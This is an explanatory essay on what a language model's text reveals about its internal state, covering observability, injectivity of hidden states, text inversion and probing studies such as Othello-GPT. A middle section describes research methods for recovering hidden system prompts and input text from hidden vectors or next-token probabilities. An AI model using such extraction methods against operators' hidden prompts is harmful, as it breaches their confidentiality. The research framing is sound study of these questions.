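The word "aha" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output does not show that the model had a realization. The activation state changes with every token, including "the", so a change at "aha" is not evidence of a realization. The word would have to reflect a more specific change, perhaps from pursuing one approach to giving it up, that happened before the word was sampled. Processing "aha" then changes the state again, but that change results from the word and would happen even if the word had been sampled by chance.

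### Text the model did not write

Many programs let a user write the beginning of the model's answer and have the model continue it. If the user types "Wait, that's an aha moment" in the model's turn, the token state is the same as if the model had produced those words itself, and so are the activations, apart from rounding differences. Two different histories have led to the same state, just as the inputs 10110 and 1 do in the parity machine.

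This state does not record who wrote the words, but it may contain evidence of who did, because the network computes at each position what is likely to come next and stores some of that computation in the cache. If the user's words are very unlike the model's, later layers may detect the mismatch. But they would find the same mismatch if the model had written those words itself by sampling unlikely tokens.

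Outside text also enters the context when a model uses a tool. For example, when the model outputs a request for a calculation, generation pauses and the program adds the result to the context. Pakniyat treats this as a jump in the state, separate from the ordinary steps of the loop. Unlike words that a user puts in the model's turn, tool results usually come with markers that identify them, and these markers become part of the token state.

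### A context that has lost its beginning

Every model has a maximum context length, and some programs handle longer texts by dropping the oldest tokens. Pakniyat describes a program that adds each new token and then keeps only the last T tokens. For GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, T is 1,024.

Here the cache can contain information that is no longer in the context. Suppose T is 4, and a network reading 10110 stores the running parity at each position. After the fifth symbol, the program drops the first, leaving 0110. If the network recomputes everything from these four symbols, the result is "even", because they contain two 1s. If the program keeps the old cache entries for the remaining positions, the result is "odd", because the network computed those entries when the first 1 was still visible. Pakniyat's proof doesn't cover this case, because it concerns adding tokens at the end.

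GPT-2 avoids the discrepancy because it adds a different vector for each position number. Dropping the first token renumbers all the others, so the old cache entries are no longer valid and the program has to recompute them. The reservation from the forum exchange applies in that case. The network can no longer reproduce the activations it used to write the start of a long poem, because it now computes them from a different context.

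A limited context also makes the number of possible token states finite. Pakniyat uses this to prove that a model that always picks the most probable token must eventually repeat itself forever, and takes this to explain the repetitive loops seen in such models. The proof is correct, but GPT-2 small has more than 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ possible contexts, and under the theorem the model could visit all of them before repeating, so loops that begin after a few dozen tokens must have another cause.

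### A conversation continued by another model

Suppose a program switches models halfway through a conversation. The text carries over, though the program must tokenize it again if the models have different vocabularies. The second model generally can't use the first model's cache, because the two have different weights and perhaps different numbers of layers, so it computes its own cache from the text.

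Whether the state has carried over to the second model depends on the level of description. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* proves that if both models gave the same probabilities after every context, their predictive classes would also be the same. The conversation would then stay in the same class even if the activations were completely different. But the same paper notes that models that are only similar may group contexts differently. In practice, the new model takes over the token state but not the activation state, and it may distinguish between two contexts that the old one treated alike.

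Levy and colleagues emphasize that how the tokens affect the next step depends on M. A model might use a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" in a way that has little to do with its ordinary meaning. Another model would then continue from the ordinary meaning and might lose something the first had relied on. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens. Both models learned from human text, which is a reason to expect them to use most phrases similarly.

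### Models that pass on vectors

The discussion so far has assumed that a model keeps keys and values for each token and draws a token at every step. Many recent models don't fit the first assumption. *Latest Exact Match Attention* describes hybrid architectures, including models from MiniMax and Kimi, that replace most attention layers with layers whose state has a fixed size. Such a layer updates the same block of numbers at each token, much as the parity machine updates its single bit, and adds no new key or value. A program that has kept the whole text can still recompute this state, but the layer cannot go back to a particular earlier token.

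Continuous-thought models depart from the second assumption because, for part of their reasoning, they feed a vector back in as the next input instead of drawing a token. Results from the last layer can therefore return to the first without being converted to a token. A vector can also hold far more information than a token. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers, the size used in the smaller Llama 3, has 65,536 bits, compared with 17 for a token. Kambhampati and colleagues approve of this approach because they think intermediate tokens should help the model and need not be readable. They also cite some evidence that the approach improves accuracy.

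The reasoning in these models consists of vectors, not tokens, so the claim that only tokens persist does not describe them well. If there is no randomness in the vectors, however, a program could still recompute them from the prompt, even though a reader cannot see them.

Haq (2026), in *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models*, built a small system in which a vector of 64 numbers carries information from text that is no longer in the context. The system updates the vector after each question and answer, and uses it to adjust how a fixed copy of GPT-2 small behaves. In the most accurate version, the vector modifies the model's effective weights, so those weights depend on the history. In the main test, the system receives a series of clues that each rule out some candidates for a secret code, and then has to name the code. GPT-2's context at the end contains only the final question, so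 two runs with different clues have the same context but need different answers.

The clues matter because they determine which candidates remain. With 16 candidates there are 65,535 possible sets of survivors, and with 32 there are about 4.3 billion. The system was only 4.0 to 4.4 percentage points less accurate than a model that could read all the clues when there were 16 candidates, but 20.9 points less accurate when there were 32. Sixty-four numbers can easily hold 32 yes-or-no entries, one for each candidate, so the problem was presumably what the system had learned to store.

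Haq also compared a deterministic version with a random one on noisy clues. In the deterministic version, the history determines the 64 numbers, so a program with the full transcript could recompute them. The random version keeps four samples of the vector, each partly determined by chance. With the exact probabilities as an extra training target, the random version matched them more closely than the deterministic version did (0.009 against 0.042, where 0 is a perfect match). Both versions almost always picked the most probable candidate.

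In an ordinary language model, the random draws choose tokens, which appear in the text, so the text is enough to recompute everything else. In Haq's random version, some draws affect only the vectors and leave no record in the transcript. Two runs could therefore have identical transcripts but different states, and might answer the next question differently.

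## How much of the state can be recovered from the output

In control theory, a system is observable if someone who sees only its inputs and outputs can work out its internal state. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the concept in 1960. A reader with the full transcript of Haq's random version cannot work out its state, because some of the random draws never reach the text.

For example, the state of a car moving at constant speed consists of its position p and its speed v. If the only sensor reports position, two readings a second apart are p and p + v. Their difference is v, so the car is observable. If the only sensor is a speedometer, every reading is v. A car ten kilometres further down the road would produce the same readings, so no number of them will give the position. Observability therefore depends on the sensor as well as on the system.

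### A machine that hides where it started

Moore's 1956 work, which showed that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine, also covers a machine whose design the experimenter knows in full. Calude, Mills and Mills (2004), in *A Uniform Approach to Test Computational Complementarity*, give its rules:

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
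| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The experimenter has this table but doesn't know which state the machine is in. For each pair of states, some input distinguishes them. State 4 can be identified immediately from its output. An input of 0 distinguishes state 2 from states 1 and 3, and an input of 1 distinguishes state 3 from states 1 and 2.

But the experimenter has to choose a first input. If it is 0, states 1 and 3 both move to state 4, and no later input can show which of them the machine started in. If it is 1, states 1 and 2 both move to state 3, with the same result. So no experiment on a single machine can establish that it started in state 1.

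Calude and Calude (2002), in *Automata*, describe this as the machine "forgetting" its past, and compare it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can measure both the position and the momentum of a particle. They point out one difference, which is that Moore's machine is in one particular state that someone could see by opening the case.

An experimenter can also find the starting state without opening the machine, given two copies in the same state. The experimenter gives 0 to one copy and 1 to the other, and the two results together always identify the starting state. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Automata, experiments with* calls this a multiple experiment and notes that a machine with a reset button would work just as well. Language models allow such experiments, since a user can usually restart from the same context as often as they like.

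The machine's present state is much easier to find than its starting state. Suppose the experimenter sees 0, enters 1, and sees 0 again. The machine started in state 1 or 2, but it must now be in state 3. After any single input, the outputs determine this machine's present state, even when they don't determine its starting state. Predicting what a system will do next requires only its present state, but explaining what it has already done requires its earlier states as well.

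### Liu and colleagues' theorem

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, were, as far as they knew, the first to ask whether language models are observable. They published a revised version in 2025 as *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*. Their model of generation has three equations:

y(t) = φ(x(t))

u(t) = π(y(t))

x(t+1) = x(t) without its oldest token, followed by u(t)

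Here x(t) is the window of the last c tokens, φ is the network, and π is the rule that picks a token u(t) from the network's result y(t). In the equations, y(t) is a vector of scores, though Liu and colleagues also use it loosely for all the activations.

Their first theorem states that an observer of the output can reconstruct the last t tokens of the window after t steps, and the whole window after c steps. This follows because each step adds the token the model has just written to the end of the window, so after t steps the last t tokens are ones the observer has seen. After c steps every token from the original prompt has dropped out, and the window contains only tokens the model wrote.

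Suppose c is 4 and the prompt is "The dog chased the". The model writes "ball across my lawn", one token at a time. After two steps the window contains "chased the ball across", and an observer who has seen only the output knows just "ball across". After four steps the window contains "ball across my lawn", and the observer knows all of it. An observer who also has the prompt knows the window at every step.

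The theorem is nearly trivial, because Liu and colleagues defined the state as the tokens, which the observer can see. It holds for any function φ, so it would also be true of a lookup table like Block's, or of a network that ignored its input and always wrote "the". Liu and colleagues write that the window can't properly be called a mental state, since it is "just a copy of the data", and that the term suits the activations better. The theorem applies to the activations only through φ, so an observer who knows the window can compute them only with the weights.

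### Where observability fails

Liu and colleagues then consider two changes to the loop that can make the state unobservable. One is to feed vectors back into the network instead of tokens, as continuous-thought models do. They prove that, with this change, nothing about the state can be recovered from the output for some networks and display rules.

The construction keeps every vector inside a limited region and displays the same symbol for the whole region. For example, suppose the state is one number that halves at each step, and the program prints a dot whenever the number is below 1. A run through 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 and a run through 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 both print three dots. The proof shows that such systems are possible, but not that actual continuous-thought models work this way. If a model wrote an answer after its vectors, the answer would usually reveal something about them, though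 the theorem for tokens would no longer guarantee it.

The other change is a hidden system prompt. A system prompt is text that the operator of a chat service puts before the user's text, often to give the model a role or rules. The user may not see it. Two different system prompts can produce different activations but the same reply.

Liu and colleagues measured how often different hidden inputs led to the same output in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. They put one of 100 candidate tokens in front of a user prompt from a set of movie-review sentences, then let the model write up to 100 tokens, always taking the most probable one. The largest group of candidates that led to the same text contained about 35% of them for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. When the hidden input was a vector made by averaging the embeddings of ten random tokens, the figures were about 70% and 15%.

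Always taking the most probable token hides smaller differences in the probabilities. Suppose all 100 candidates are equally likely, so that identifying one takes log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits. If the text narrows them to 35, it has supplied log₂(100/35) = 1.5 bits. A hundred tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary could in principle carry about 1,560 bits.

These results concern two old models and a hidden prompt of a single token. Real system prompts are much longer, and operators write them to change the model's behaviour, so they probably affect the text more. But there are also far more possible prompts to tell apart.

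As with Moore's machine, the choice of input matters. Liu and colleagues searched for the user prompt that best separated the hidden tokens, and found one that cut the largest group in GPT-2 to about 1% of 1,000 candidates. This prompt was a vector that did not correspond to any actual token. They leave open whether a better prompt could separate all the hidden tokens.

The word "feelings" in the 2024 title comes from a definition by the American Psychological Association. Liu and colleagues simplify it to self-contained experiences evoked by sensations or thought, and identify these with state trajectories that the output doesn't reveal. They conclude that ordinary language models cannot have feelings in this sense, but models with hidden system prompts can. They pose the question partly in jest and do not suggest that models are sentient. Oddly, an operator could end the model's feelings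 by publishing the system prompt, without changing the model, because the definition depends on what an observer can learn about the state.

### From activations back to the text

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, different hidden tokens almost always led to different activations, even when the text was the same. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that the function from a context to the last hidden vector (the residual stream at the final position after the last layer) is almost surely injective. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

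"Almost surely" refers to the random weights a model has when training starts. Suppose a model had only two weights, a and b, and computed 2a + b for one context and a + 3b for another. The results would be equal only if a = 2b. This equation describes a line in the plane of all possible values of a and b, and a point picked at random from the whole plane has probability zero of landing on that line.

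The proof extends this to real networks in three steps:

1. For any two contexts, the squared distance between their hidden vectors is a function of the weights. The function is real-analytic, meaning that it is equal to a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like the line in the plane.
2. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that separate the two contexts, for example by having an attention head look at the first position where they differ. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore keep them apart with probability 1.
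3. A step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, can stretch or bend the space of possible weights. It cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

The vocabulary and context length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of contexts, and the result holds for all of them at once. It requires smooth components and starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution. It can fail if someone deliberately gives two tokens the same embedding, and it doesn't cover a network that rounds its numbers.

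Every real network rounds its numbers, so its last hidden vector can take only finitely many values. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are more possible contexts of 3,946 tokens than that, so some of them must share a last hidden vector. Nearly all of these contexts are gibberish, and the count gives no reason to expect that two texts anyone would write share one.

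Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions directly. They compared the last hidden vectors of every pair among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, drawn from Wikipedia, web pages, other text collections and Python code. No two prompts came closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶ in any of the models. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended each token in the vocabulary in turn, and again found no collisions. For Google's Gemma 3 1B, this test covered more than 343 billion pairs. They also found no collisions after rounding the weights of several models to 4 bits.

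The theorem affects Liu and colleagues' account of meaning, which defines the meaning of a context as the set of all contexts with the same φ. They write that countably many contexts share each meaning. But if different contexts always produce different last hidden vectors, then in exact arithmetic each set will normally contain only one context, at least up to the maximum length. "The dog chased the ball" and "The ball was chased by the dog" would have different meanings, and so would two texts that differ by a space. A useful definition would have to treat approximately equal values of φ as the same, which raises the problems described earlier for probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58.

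If different texts give different vectors, it should be possible to recover the text from the vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that does this given the model's weights and the hidden vector at every position. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one gives the right vector. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position in turn. For a 20-token prompt to GPT-2, this takes at most 20 × 50,257 attempts, or about a million. With only the vector at the last position, the search could take up to 50,257²⁰ attempts, or roughly 10⁹⁴. The theorem implies that only one prompt fits in exact arithmetic, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient way to find it.

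SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search on GPT-2. Their program gradually adjusts a vector until the network's result matches the hidden vector, then looks for a token with a nearby embedding. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts from web pages exactly when it considered up to 2,000 nearby tokens, and 97.5% when it considered 10,000 and searched for longer. Most of the errors were common function words, whose embeddings lie close together, while it recovered words with more content almost perfectly. In a direct comparison, SIPIT got every prompt right and was at least 27 times faster.

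The errors came from the search, not from missing information. When the program chose a wrong token, the network's hidden vector no longer matched the target, and by the end of the prompt the accumulated error was about ten billion times larger than for a correct recovery. The program could therefore detect the failure without the original text.

### What the probabilities reveal

Recovering the text in this way requires access to the hidden vectors. Some services also return next-token probabilities, and these contain nearly everything in the last hidden vector. Call this vector h and the final weight matrix W, so that the scores are Wh. Dividing one probability by another cancels the total in the softmax formula, so at T = 1

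log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = scoreᵢ − scoreⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

where wᵢ is the row of W for token i. Each ratio gives one linear equation for h. If h has D numbers, then D independent equations are enough to determine it.

In the example with "cat", "ball" and "car", suppose h is (2, 1) and the rows of W are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "ball" and (0, 0.1) for "car". The scores are then 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, as before. From the probabilities alone, an observer can compute log(p(cat)/p(car)) = 1.9 and log(p(ball)/p(car)) = 0.9. If they also know W, they can solve for h. The second log ratio gives 0.9 × h₂ = 0.9, so h₂ = 1. The first gives h₁ − 0.1 × h₂ = 1.9, so h₁ = 2.

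Someone who doesn't know W is left with (1.9, 0.9), which is h after an unknown linear map that is the same for every context. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove the general result in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. It requires D + 1 probabilities, not the full list. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, that would be about 4,600 probabilities out of 100,277, based on an outside estimate of D. The equations may not be independent if some tokens have nearly the same rows in W, so in practice Nazir and colleagues use 100 extra tokens and pick them at random.

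For many purposes, not knowing the map matters little. Suppose a linear probe on h predicts whether an intermediate result is correct. If the map loses no information, some linear probe on the transformed vector makes the same predictions. An observer with enough labelled examples could fit that probe without seeing the weights.

The probabilities also help to uncover hidden prompts. Nazir and colleagues trained a second model to guess the prompt from the transformed vectors over many steps of generation. For Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 51% of the prompts in its main test exactly, compared with 21% for an earlier method that uses only the generated text. On prompts from a different collection, it recovered 13%. By the injectivity theorem, a single exact vector should in principle identify the whole context, but a trained model that guesses from examples recovers far less.

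### Counting bits

These results seem to conflict with the earlier comparison between a vector of 65,536 bits and a token, which carries at most log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits. It is hard to see how a text could determine so much more information than it contains, especially as the network computes many such vectors for each token.

The space needed to store something can be much larger than the uncertainty about it. In the earlier example of adding the integers from 1 to n, specifying n takes about 10 bits if it is between 1 and 1,000. For n = 1,000, the loop produces 1,000 running totals, which take 19,000 bits to store at 19 bits each. But anyone who knows the program and n can work out every total, so the totals add no uncertainty.

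The same is true of a language model. If H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for probabilities, then

H(activations | weights and context) = 0

Someone who has the weights but not the context can be no more uncertain about the activations than about the context. For a context of 1,000 tokens, that uncertainty is at most 16,610 bits, however many gigabytes the activations fill. A hidden vector could take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values, but contexts of this length can produce at most 2¹⁶⁶¹⁰ of them.

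Someone with the weights and the context is uncertain about the model's next activation state only because the next token is drawn at random. After "The dog chased", this uncertainty is the 1.22 bits computed earlier, and it is gone once they see "ball".

The 16.6-bit calculation is still correct for someone who sees only the token "ball". They have neither the weights nor the rest of the context, and one token doesn't contain enough information to replace them.

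### Three observers

How much of the state an observer can recover depends on what they have besides the text and whether they can see the full context.

| The observer has | If the whole context is visible | If a system prompt is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| the text | the token state, but none of the activations | the visible part of the token state |
| the text and the next-token probabilities | also the last hidden vector at each step, up to a linear map | the same vectors, which contain clues to the prompt |
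| the text and the weights | every activation, apart from rounding differences | the activations for any system prompt they guess |

Most users of chat services are in the first row. They can quote the complete token state of a conversation but can't compute any activations from it. Researchers who work with open models such as Llama and companies studying their own models are in the last row.

Having the weights doesn't make up for not having the context. The 35% figure for GPT-2 already applies to an observer who has the weights and can run the model on all 100 candidates. This observer still finds that 35 of them lead to the same text. If the observer also had the probabilities, they could probably tell the 35 apart, since the hidden vectors would almost certainly differ.

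The claim that a model's text reveals its internal state may therefore be true for one reader and false for another. For a reader who has the weights and the whole context, it is true of any text, even if the model copied the text, a user typed it in the model's place, or it is nonsense. This reader uses the text only as input for recomputing the activations and does not rely on its meaning.

Recomputing the activations is also not enough to understand them. Someone with the weights of the model that wrote "aha" could run it on the same text and list every activation before and after the word. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the layer outputs alone come to about 131 million numbers for a text of 1,000 tokens. To tell whether the model had switched from one approach to another, the person would also need to know which patterns in these numbers, if any, represent an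 approach to the problem, and whether the rest of the network uses those patterns.

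## When an internal pattern represents something

Smoke carries information about fire, because anyone who sees it has reason to think something is burning. A street map of Toronto carries information about the city in the same sense, but drivers also use it to choose their turns, and this works because its lines match the streets. Someone who used the map only to soak up spilled milk would be using the paper and not the information. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman gives these examples and uses the word "representation" only for things that work as the map does for a driver.

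Machine learning researchers often use "representation" for any activation between a network's input and its output. The philosopher William Ramsey called a similarly loose usage "utterly vacuous", since it makes every intermediate cause a representation. Someone who claims that a pattern in a model represents "this approach has failed" means more than that the pattern is an intermediate cause.

### Three criteria

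Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, considers a system S that performs a task D, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. Each input s produces a vector of activations h(s), and h(D) is the set of all these vectors. They represent a property Z if they meet three criteria:

- **Information.** h(D) bears information about Z.
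- **Use.** S uses this information to perform D.
- **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for h(s) to misrepresent Z for an input s in D.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. "Information" here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

If a square on a game board is equally likely to be black, white or empty, the entropy H(Z) of its state Z is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Activations that fully determine Z carry all 1.58 bits. A probe that predicts Z well from the activations on new inputs shows that they carry much of this information.

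Harding would test for use by removing the information about Z from a vector, leaving the rest of the vector alone, and checking whether the output gets worse. Removing only that information is hard, because one vector can carry information about many properties at once.

The misrepresentation criterion is meant to explain mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, an older Google model, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains the error by saying the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation works only if activations can be wrong about a word's part of speech. Smoke, by contrast, cannot be wrong about fire, because if a smoke machine sets off a panic, the people who panicked made the mistake.

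Correlation alone can't explain how a pattern could misrepresent something. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a brain area that responds identically to faces and to objects that look like faces. One could say that the area's activity carries information about "faces or face-like objects", in which case its response is never wrong. Its response to a face-like object counts as a mistake only if we also assume, for example, that the area's job is to pick out faces.

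The experiments described so far meet different criteria. The probe that predicts whether an intermediate result is correct shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The components that Troitskii and colleagues added change the reasoning, but the evidence for what those components represent comes mostly from the text the model produced afterward. Replacing "spider" with "ant" comes closest to meeting all three criteria, because the altered activations represented the wrong animal and the model's answer was wrong in a way that matched.

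### Two other accounts

Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state R to represent a feature z: R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. "Robust" means that small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour. Unlike Harding, Yetman does not tie representation to a particular task, arguing that a map of Toronto should help explain every trip across the city, not just one.

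Yetman also drops Harding's misrepresentation condition, which requires correct representations to explain success and incorrect ones to explain failure. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a map that shows only the highways correctly will serve a driver who stays on them. So success depends on how the driver uses the map as well as on its accuracy.

That is a good objection to inferring success or failure directly from a representation, but it is less clear that the objection removes the need for the criterion, which only requires that error be possible. The map with the wrong side streets misrepresents them even if the driver never notices. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a case where the notion of misrepresentation helps. A network that almost implements a certain circuit treats two different inputs as the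 same and gives the wrong label, and a natural explanation for the label is that the network misrepresented the inputs.

Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models satisfy several philosophical theories of representation. On informational accounts, a state represents something by carrying information about it. The strictest version, from Fred Dretske, says that a state carries the information that p only if p is certain given the state and background conditions. Others only require the state to make p more probable. Causal accounts, which Goldstein and Levinstein take from Jerry Fodor, add that the state must help produce the system's behaviour. They argue that this addition is needed because a probe that has learned the rules of a board game could read the list of moves from a model's activations and compute the position itself, even if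 the model never did.

### Why information is too cheap

By the injectivity theorem, a model's last hidden vector almost surely determines the whole context. The network computes this vector from the vectors at any earlier layer, so together those vectors must determine the context too. Anything that follows from the text can therefore be recovered in principle from every layer, including facts the model has probably never computed, such as whether the number of letters in the prompt is prime.

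Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give a short proof for BERT. Let S be a sentence, T a property of its words, such as their parts of speech, and BERT(S) the vectors that the model computes. If BERT is injective, some function BERT⁻¹ turns the vectors back into the sentence. Processing data can lose information but never add any, so

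I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

Both ends contain the same amount of information about grammar, so everything between them does too. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much of this information as the sentence does, and we would learn about English from a perfect probe but nothing about BERT.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the same point without the mathematics. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and a system can share a lot of information with its surroundings without any of its states serving as a representation.

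### Limits on the probe

Real probes are far from perfect, and researchers have tried to make use of this. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random. They then trained probes to predict these labels from the activations of ELMo, another older language model. Nothing in ELMo could correspond to the random labels, so a probe could succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

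| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network's accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents, because the network is almost as accurate on labels that ELMo cannot represent.

Pimentel and colleagues object that this penalises probes for memorising well, when memorising is part of knowing a language. They argue that the best probe for measuring information is the most accurate one. But they concede that researchers may really want to know how easy the information is to extract, and that nobody had defined this well. Their Turkish results show why ease of extraction matters. Their probes got less information about parts of speech from BERT than from a much simpler model that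 gives each word one fixed vector, even though in theory BERT's vectors contain at least as much.

One definition of ease is usable information, the information that a chosen family of probes can extract. Suppose a vector consists of two numbers, a and b, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether they are equal. The vector determines the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, and its best prediction under the usual training loss is a probability of one half in all four cases, so the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. If the next layer computes whether a and b are equal and stores the result as a third number, the usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays the same. A network can therefore create usable information by computing, and it makes sense to ask at which layer it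 does so.

Choosing a family of probes is harder. Harding suggests that a probe should approximate how the later layers read the vector, and proposes two rough limits. The probe should be linear, and no smaller probe of the same type should perform as well. Neither limit is certain to match what the later layers do.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they want to rule out. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

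### Othello-GPT

The best-studied test case is a small model that plays the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. If the player to move has a disc on A1, the opponent has one on B1 and C1 is empty, C1 is a legal move.

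In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. It received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and was trained only to predict the next move. On new games, its most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. On a test set that included such games, its error rate was 0.02%.

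The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% at the seventh layer. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time. The untrained network's activations almost surely determine the moves too, so they also contain the information needed to work out the board. The gap between 26% and 1.7% therefore measures how much more accessible that information is to a probe in the trained network.

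To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, say from white to black. They repeated the adjustment at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers otherwise tended to undo it. In the example above, changing B1 to the player's own colour should make C1 illegal, unless another line of discs still allows it. The researchers compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board and counted both missing and extra moves as errors. Over 1,000 test positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors with the intervention and 2.68 without it.

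They did the same with 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The model could not have memorised which moves follow such a board, because no sequence of moves in its training data led to one. These results also meet the criterion of misrepresentation, because after the change the activations represented a board that did not match the actual game, and the model chose moves that suited that board.

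The probes that worked were small neural networks, so they might have computed the board from something simpler, a doubt that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed much of this doubt by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with about 75% with the old ones.

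The example of a and b explains the difference. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so finding its colour means checking whether two facts match, which a linear probe cannot do. The model was trained to predict moves for both sides, and "mine" and "yours" let it apply the same rule on every turn.

A linear code also makes intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single vector at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors. They also erased a disc by adding a vector for "empty", with 0.02 errors.

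### Board or local rules

Othello-GPT can also be described as relying on a large collection of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from earlier work, in which one neuron in an early layer responds when a player has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is rough, since B4 might not have changed hands, and it applies only to particular squares, so the same pattern one row down would need another neuron.

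Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, using the contents of the board and the latest move as inputs. These trees accounted well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They also switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a square legal and checked whether the model still predicted that square. Excluding squares near the centre, the square's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, and in 8% of positions where a different pattern made the square legal. So in most positions with the pattern, something else in the network kept the probability from falling that far.

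This is evidence against the idea that the model applies one compact procedure to the whole board. It is weaker evidence against a board representation, because many of the local rules take the board as their input. A neuron that responds when one square is empty, the next is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine" can do so only if those three facts are available to it. The rules seem to describe how the model updates and reads its board.

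The model sometimes seems to find legal moves without using the complete board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were correct with the earliest at which the legal moves were correct. From about halfway through the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. Changing the model's internal board in late positions still changed its moves, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model probably uses both the board and some shortcuts.

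How well a model represents the board also depends on its training. Li and colleagues trained another copy on about 112,000 championship games. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the probes trained on it never got below an error rate of 9.4%. Vafa and colleagues, who tested the Manhattan models, found that this copy often treats the same position differently depending on how the game reached it, while the copy trained on random games does much better. The championship copy was trained on far fewer games, and those games covered a much narrower range of positions because the players avoided bad moves.

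### Later results

The main finding has held up well in other models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a network with one layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

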